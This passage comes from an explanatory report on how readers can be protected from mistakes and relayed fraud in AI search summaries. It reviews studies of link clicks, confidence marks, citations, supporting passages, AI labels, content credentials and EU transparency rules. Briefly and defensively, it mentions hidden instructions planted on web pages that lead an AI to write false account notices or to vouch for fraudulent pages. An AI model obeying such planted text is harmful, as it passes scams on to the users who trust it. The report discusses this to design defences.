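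In everyday use, people seldom open the links in AI summaries. Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, including nearly 69,000 Google searches, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. People clicked a link inside an AI summary in just 1% of visits to pages that had one, according to PPC Land's *AI search summaries reduce link clicks for Google users*. The figure is a share of visits, not of users as The Decoder's headline says. If anything, it is slightly too high, because Pew counted clicks on links that appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results as clicks in the summary.

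People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one. Summaries may not have caused all of this difference, because Google shows them more often for some searches than for others. When Li and Aral ran 11,372 queries in seven countries, a summary appeared for 49% of questions but only 4% of searches for a particular website. Someone looking for a website is likely to click on it with or without a summary.

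The 1% figure holds regardless of that comparison, and such a low click rate limits how much a link can protect readers. Suppose 1,000 people read a summary that contains a scammer's phone number and a link to the scammer's page. At Pew's rate, about ten open the page and could notice something wrong. The other 990 see only that the answer has a source. People may check more often when money is at stake, but Pew's average covers every kind of search, so it doesn't show whether they do.

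In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), people checked answers far more often, but many still accepted wrong ones. The researchers gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and a chatbot whose suggested answer was wrong half the time. Its answers included links, and a button below the chat opened a Google search for the question. Participants could also use any other site, and they earned a small payment for accuracy. They installed a browser extension that recorded the pages they visited.

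Of the participants, 82 visited pages other than AI tools on all six questions, and 63 did not do so on any. People who wanted to check almost always looked beyond the chatbot's links, which accounted for only 1% of those pages. People who generally trusted chatbots checked less, and people checked more when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot. Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no detectable difference to how much they checked. Participants therefore checked according to their habits and expectations, not because they could sense which answers were wrong.

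Visiting more ordinary web pages did not predict better accuracy. This may partly reflect the choice of questions, because the researchers took the chatbot's wrong answers from common mistakes in search results. For example, the chatbot sometimes named French Guiana, a French territory, as the country with the most forest per person, and a quick search could have seemed to confirm this. People who were struggling may also have opened more pages, which would hide any benefit of checking.

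The experiment shows that web access alone is not enough to prevent mistakes, but it didn't measure how many mistakes access prevented, because everyone could search the web. Participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot used a friendly, enthusiastic tone and emojis.

Yazan and colleagues planned to use questions that AI systems had previously failed, but current models could answer most of them. As assistants improve, people who check an answer will usually find it was right. Checking may then seem like a waste of time, much as responding to warnings does after many false alarms.

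### Confidence marks that helped

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested confidence marks on a practical decision. Participants imagined running a delivery business and had to work out which of two cars had more cargo space relative to its length.

In the first experiment, 90 people used either an AI tool or an ordinary search engine. The AI users took about half as long and were just as accurate on the four easy comparisons. In the fifth comparison, the AI tended to give the wrong cargo space for one car, and only 47% of its users chose correctly, compared with 93% of search engine users. Many AI users probably didn't notice the mistake, since both groups rated their results as equally reliable.

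In the second experiment, 120 people used an AI tool. One group saw plain answers. A second group saw a red mark on any measurement that the model had given a probability of 50% or less, and a third group also saw green marks on the more probable ones.

On the comparison where the AI made mistakes, 26% of people chose correctly without marks, 53% with red marks and 58% with both colours. Accuracy on the easy comparisons was high in all three groups. The marks improved discrimination by making people more careful with wrong answers without putting them off right ones. Ratings of the tool's reliability barely changed, so a survey of trust would not have shown the improvement.

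The marks showed people which number to check, and checking took only another query. Among people who had asked the AI for the whole comparison at once, 15 of 31 asked a useful follow-up question when the marks showed a problem, compared with 2 of 19 in the group without marks. Li and Aral's participants had no decision to make and no quick way to settle a doubt, which may be why similar colours mostly affected their trust.

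Spatharioti and colleagues also made sure the marks would be useful. They gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first about the difficult comparison. The red marks therefore tended to appear on mistakes, and a second query usually produced the right number. In everyday use, however, an assistant can be confident and wrong, and may repeat the mistake when asked again.

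Relayed fraud poses a more basic problem, because the marks reflected how likely the model was to write a number, which has little to do with whether the number is fraudulent. A model that copies a scammer's phone number from a web page would probably be very confident about each digit. The app would then mark the number green, making the scam look safer than it would with no marks.

### Sources and search results that helped

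*Human Trust in AI Search* measured ratings, but *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) measured whether people answered questions correctly after seeing an AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, accuracy depended on what came with its answer:

| Shown with the AI's wrong answer | Participants who answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Sources only | 31.8% |
| Sources and an explanation | 23.1% |
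| Neither | 21.8% |
| Explanation only | 17.2% |

Sources made people more likely to accept the AI's correct answers as well as to reject its wrong ones, which is the best evidence here in favour of ordinary citations. Participants spent longer on the task when they had sources, especially when the AI was wrong, so at least some of them seem to have used the sources to check its answers.

The benefit was limited, since more than two-thirds of answers were wrong even with sources. Most of the benefit disappeared when the AI explained its reasoning. Assistants usually give reasons along with their citations, and a persuasive explanation may make readers feel they don't need to check.

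Another approach is to show evidence the assistant did not choose. In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 560 people rated the accuracy of nine AI answers, of which three were correct, three contained a subtle mistake and three were plainly false. For instance, the subtly wrong version of an answer about swallowing chewing gum was mostly right but claimed that gum can often block the intestines.

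One group saw only the answers, a second also saw the top three Google results for each question, and a third had to search for themselves and upload a screenshot of the results. The researchers decided at random who had to search, so this comparison avoids the main problem with Ding's data on checking.

| Average accuracy rating, from 1 to 5 | Correct answer | Subtle mistake | Plainly false | Gap between correct and subtle |
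|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 | 0.32 |
| Results shown beside the answer | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 | 0.62 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 | 0.74 |

Search results roughly doubled the gap between people's ratings of correct answers and their ratings of subtly wrong ones. Showing results beside the answer made people more sceptical of false answers without reducing their belief in true ones. People who searched for themselves also became more confident in the true answers. These ratings don't show whether people would have acted differently.

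The search results contained at least one correct answer about 91% of the time, which probably explains most of the benefit. The results also came from a separate search for the question, whereas a citation usually leads back to the page the assistant relied on. If that page is fraudulent, the reader needs evidence from another source. An assistant that relays a tax helpline number could look up the tax authority separately and show the number from its official site beside the one in the summary, so that most readers could spot a mismatch in seconds.

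Both groups that saw search results gave the AI lower overall ratings, at 3.34 and 3.33 out of 5, than the group that saw none, at 3.55. Nahar and colleagues suggest that participants became more aware of the AI's mistakes or disliked the extra work. A company that judged the feature by customer satisfaction could remove it even though it helped people recognise false answers.

### Showing the supporting passage

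To check an ordinary citation, a reader has to open the page, find the right passage, compare it with the answer and return to the chat. Checking would take less work if the app displayed the exact supporting passage beside the claim.

*Traceable Text* (2024) examines how well people can use links from individual phrases in an AI summary to the matching phrases in the source. It also describes an earlier design by Hennigen and colleagues that places references to the relevant data fields within text generated from structured data.

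*Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) presents a more elaborate design for summaries of many documents. The software splits each sentence into separate claims and labels each one as supported, contradicted or lacking evidence. A sentence's background colour shows whether it may have a problem, and readers can open the sentence to find the doubtful claim and the documents that contain relevant evidence. This saves them from checking every claim, but the labels are automated judgements, so a reader who accepts "supported" without looking at the passage is no better protected than one who is reassured by a link.

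For a passage to be worth checking, the app should copy it directly from the page, because a model could misquote it. Developers can already do this with Anthropic's web fetch tool, which gives the exact position of each supporting passage. The app should also include enough of the surrounding text to show what the passage is about. In Li and Aral's inflation answer, a sentence about cutting taxes might have seemed to support the claim, but the article's title would have shown that the article was about deflation.

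Each passage would also need an origin label, like the frame suggested earlier for summarised pages. Showing a passage for every sentence would fill the screen, so it would make more sense to show passages automatically for claims that people are likely to act on, such as phone numbers, prices and medical doses, and on request for the rest.

This design should work best when the assistant has distorted its source. Anyone who saw the BBC's original headlines beside Apple's false alert could have noticed the mistake. The design might also expose some planted instructions. If the app showed the text behind ChatGPhish's false account notice, the reader would see an instruction telling an AI to write the notice. The app would have to display that text even if the page's author had hidden it.

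A supporting passage offers little protection when the assistant accurately summarises a fraudulent page. The scammer's phone number in the summary would match the one on the page, which might make the reader more confident. The origin label might help if the publisher's name looked wrong for a tax authority, but the official number from a separate search would be a much clearer warning.

An experiment could compare an ordinary link, a supporting passage, and a supporting passage with a result from a separate search. Participants would see accurate summaries of honest pages, distorted summaries of honest pages, and accurate summaries of fraudulent pages, then decide whether to call a number or follow advice. If the supporting passage helped only with the distorted summaries, companies would have good reason to use it against AI mistakes but would need something else to protect people from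 fraud.

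## Disclaimers and labels that say AI wrote the text

Citations and supporting passages give readers something to check. Many AI products also show a simpler notice, such as "AI-generated" or a warning that the assistant can make mistakes. This notice stays the same regardless of the answer's content.

A label on relayed content can show that a machine produced the wording, or it can show whose claim it is. Suppose an assistant summarises a swindler's page about tax refunds and passes on the page's fake helpline number. The label "AI-generated" is accurate because the model wrote the summary, but it doesn't identify the source of the number. The same label would be accurate on a summary of the tax authority's own site, so it can't help readers tell the fake number from the real one. Apple's italicised notifications had the same limit, since the italics showed only that software had reworded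 a headline.

A reader could also wrongly conclude from the label that the AI came up with the number, and may then worry about a model's mistake when the real danger is a stranger's fraud. Only a label that identifies the number's source would show whose claim it was.

### Telling readers who wrote a message

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* tested whether the same text is more or less persuasive depending on who readers are told wrote it. The researchers recruited 1,725 Americans in July 2024 and kept the 1,601 who passed an attention check. Each person read a short argument about one of four policies, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the arguments, and the researchers corrected the factual errors. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the argument, told others that a human policy expert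 wrote it, and gave the rest no author.

Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading. They also rated their confidence, the argument's accuracy and how likely they were to share it. The arguments moved opinions by an average of 9.74 points on the support scale. The paper's summary and Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, give this figure in percentage points, but it doesn't mean that a tenth of readers changed sides.

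Of those who saw a label, 92% believed it, but it had no detectable effect on how much the argument changed their views. People who thought an AI had written the argument ended up 0.11 points more supportive than people who saw no author, with a 95% interval from −1.73 to +1.96. At the low end of that interval, the AI label would have removed less than a fifth of the argument's effect. Ratings of accuracy and willingness to share didn't differ significantly either. Of the groups the researchers examined, only older people responded less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

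The arguments were factual and well supported, so participants had little reason to reject them because of who wrote them. The word "expert" may also have made the AI label reassuring. The experiment is good evidence that people can notice and believe a label without changing their minds, but it included no false arguments, so it didn't test whether a label helps people reject them.

Labels seem to matter little in conversation too. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes a study in which GPT-4o argued with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert". The conversations weakened people's beliefs in both groups.

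In *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024), 1,641 people rated news stories, travel descriptions, health articles or jokes. Humans had written all the texts, but the researchers labeled each one as the work of a human, a human with AI assistance, or an AI. The labels didn't affect ratings of trustworthiness, originality or presentation, but participants considered the creator less qualified when they believed AI was involved. They also had different ideas of what "AI-generated" meant, including how much of the work a person had done. The label may therefore leave readers unsure even about how the wording was produced.

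### Labels on true and false posts

A label could affect how well people tell true content from false even if it leaves average trust unchanged. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang (2026) found that a label made people worse at telling them apart. They showed 433 people in China eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, in the style of the social network Weibo. GPT-4 had written all eight, four of them accurate and four based on rumours that experts had debunked. Some of the posts, chosen at random, had a red notice above them saying that the content "was detected as being generated by AI".

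On a five-point scale, the notice lowered the credibility of true posts by about 0.21 points and raised that of false ones by about 0.71. According to the study's statistical model, people rated true posts 0.84 points higher than false ones when neither had a notice. When both had one, people could no longer tell them apart, rating the false posts 0.09 points higher, a difference small enough to be chance.

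Lin and Zhang suggest that the label made people think of machines as objective, which helped false posts that sounded factual. They add that true posts may have suffered because people see AI as cold and poor at explaining. The wording may also have contributed, since a red notice that something had been "detected" could suggest that the platform had screened the post and found nothing else wrong with it.

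The result needs to be replicated before anyone designs a product around it, because the experiment used only four false posts and the effect depended heavily on the topic. Among people with average attitudes to AI, the notice raised the credibility of false food posts by 1.05 points, so its effect on the false posts about disease must have been much smaller. The researchers propose adding a second notice saying that nobody has independently verified the information, but they didn't test this.

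American experiments with images found that labels made people more sceptical. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 people social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. Some labels described how someone had made the image, while others warned that it might deceive. In the first of two experiments, these labels reduced belief in the post's claim by the following amounts, compared with no label:

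| Label | Change in belief, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| AI-generated | −0.14 |
| Manipulated | −0.27 |
| False | −0.23 |

In the second experiment, belief fell by 0.34 in response to a label with the words "generated using artificial intelligence" and a warning that the image could mislead people. Labelling an image only as AI-generated had little effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on it.

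Every image in these experiments was misleading, so greater scepticism was always the right response. Wittenberg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an AI label made both true and false headlines seem less accurate, because readers assumed that an AI had made up the whole story. Those readers thought the claim itself came from an AI, when the label was only about the wording. In the tax example, the same assumption would make people doubt the authority's real helpline as much as the scammer's.

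An AI label can therefore lower belief, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on the content and the audience. A warning that content may mislead seems to work better, but someone has to decide which content needs one.

### A disclaimer about the chatbot's data

A general disclaimer avoids that decision by covering every answer. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested one on 508 people in Germany in October 2023. Participants imagined that a friend wanted advice on buying sunscreen with extremely small particles called nanoparticles, then read a conversation in which a fictional chatbot, ChatAI, answered questions about the health risks. Half first saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its answers might be of poor quality.

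The disclaimer had no significant effect on trust in the chatbot or on the credibility of its answers. According to the supplement to *AI Talking Science*, trust averaged 4.77 out of 7 with the disclaimer and 4.91 without it, and credibility averaged 4.62 with it and 4.79 without. People who saw the disclaimer found the chatbot slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the team had decided in advance would matter. Trust was much more strongly related to people's existing attitudes to chatbots than to the disclaimer.

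One possible reason is that people didn't take in the disclaimer, as happened with the one-time disclaimer in HAT-Lab. More than half of the participants failed a question about whether the researchers had told them about the chatbot's data. Excluding these people didn't change the result, so inattention can't be the whole explanation. Greussing and colleagues also suggest that the disclaimer was too generic, since it didn't specify which part of the answer might be wrong. The advice was accurate, so a disclaimer that lowered trust would have made people doubt sound information.

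In a second experiment, in February 2024, 1,059 people read the same information from either ChatAI or a scientist, "Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt". Participants rated the scientist as more trustworthy than the chatbot (5.64 against 5.11) and the information as more credible when it came from the scientist (5.38 against 4.96). The team had expected people to trust the chatbot more because they would see a machine as impartial.

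This suggests that an assistant can reduce the credibility of what it relays. If it summarised the professor's advice without naming her, readers might trust the advice less than if she had given it directly. An anonymous web page could still gain credibility from the same assistant, but the experiment didn't include one. An origin label would help in both cases by letting readers judge the professor and the unknown website separately.

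The researchers also varied how the text appeared. People found the answer more objective and credible when it appeared gradually, with typing indicators, than when it appeared all at once, whether the source was the scientist or the chatbot. The typing display had a clearer effect than the disclaimer, although it gave readers no information about whether the advice was sound.

### Verdicts on particular headlines

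A specific verdict may influence readers more than a general label. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025), 1,000 people rated the accuracy of 21 political headlines from 0 to 10, along with their willingness to share them. One group saw only the headlines. A second also saw labels from Ground News, which classifies the political leaning of news coverage, and a third saw the same labels reversed. The fourth saw ChatGPT's verdict on each headline, which could be "accurate", "somewhat accurate", "unverified" or "inaccurate".

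Participants of different political views gave the highest accuracy ratings to headlines ChatGPT called accurate and the lowest to those it called inaccurate. The researchers also randomly varied the numbers of likes, shares and comments, but these made no significant difference to the ratings.

The size of ChatGPT's influence is hard to judge because it assessed the headlines itself, and those it called inaccurate may have looked doubtful to readers anyway. A stronger test would randomly assign different verdicts to the same headline. The comparison with Ground News is also uneven, because its labels describe political leaning rather than accuracy. Despite the paper's title, the Ground News labels raised average accuracy ratings slightly more than ChatGPT's verdicts did.

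Even the reversed labels raised average ratings above those of the group with no labels. People may have found a headline more believable simply because an assessment appeared beside it. An AI company should therefore test deliberately wrong labels before concluding that correct ones help.

An assistant could warn readers of the tax page, "This page does not belong to the tax authority." Unlike the label "AI-generated", that warning would give them a reason to doubt this particular phone number. If the assistant were wrong about the page, its influence would harm readers by sending them to a swindler or putting them off the real helpline. Hoq and colleagues warn that people may defer too readily to the AI and stop examining the news for themselves.

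A planted instruction could also make the model call a fraudulent page accurate, so the app should base its verdict on a source the page's author can't edit, such as an official list of government phone numbers.

### Signed records attached to files

*Content credentials* are signed records attached to a photograph, video or other media file that describe where it came from. A camera or editing program records how the file was made or changed. It then calculates a short code from the file's exact data and signs the code and the record with a secret key. Anyone can use software to check the signature with the matching public key. If someone has altered the file since, the code no longer matches the data.

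Unlike an "AI-generated" label, a credential can help show whose file it is as well as how it was made. But it doesn't show that the content isn't misleading. A real company can sign a misleading advert, just as Burton's company with the reassuring name could pass an identity check for its certificate.

Users may not make this distinction. Wittenberg and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged content's credibility by signs of its origin, even when those signs revealed little about whether it was true. A visible credential could therefore work like the padlock and make a deceptive file more convincing.

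Credentials also stop working when an assistant turns a file into chat text. Suppose the tax authority publishes a signed document about refunds, and an assistant summarises it in two sentences. The signature covers the document's exact data, so it can't verify the summary, and the chat has no copy of the file to carry the credentials. Someone who copied a sentence word for word into a chat would lose them in the same way.

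The app could check the signature before the model reads the document and show the signer's name in a reserved display area beside the summary. But the signature would verify only the original document. If the model changed a deadline in the summary, the tax authority's name would appear beside a mistake the authority hadn't made, as the BBC's name appeared on Apple's false alert.

### What EU law requires

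Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to disclose some uses of AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes three duties that apply to text and media:

- Companies that offer chatbots must make sure people know from the start that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.
- Companies that offer systems for generating text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect that an AI made it. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.
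- Organisations that use AI to produce deepfakes, or to write text informing the public about matters of public interest, must label the result visibly.

A fourth duty covers systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

These duties address whether a machine produced the content. None of them requires an assistant to name the third party whose claim it is relaying. The exception for public-interest text comes closest to addressing whose claim it is, because it requires that a person has reviewed the substance and that someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. But meeting those conditions only allows an organisation to omit the AI label.

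In its voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, the Commission asks companies to combine digitally signed metadata with watermarks that people can't perceive, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). A watermark on the assistant's summary would help software recognise the model's wording.

Some of the most dangerous parts of a relayed message may not need a mark. The European Commission says the marking duty doesn't cover source code or short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters. That probably exempts a helpline number on its own and a command that a reader pastes into Terminal, although any explanation around them would still need a mark.

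The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list fraud among the risks that the duties are meant to reduce. According to the guidelines, a platform that only distributes other people's AI content has no labelling duty under the Act, though the Commission strongly encourages it to preserve existing marks. Preserving these marks could help readers who would otherwise mistake AI-generated content for a person's work. It would have done little for the victim of the disk-space guide, who could already see that ChatGPT had written the instructions and may have followed them partly for that reason.
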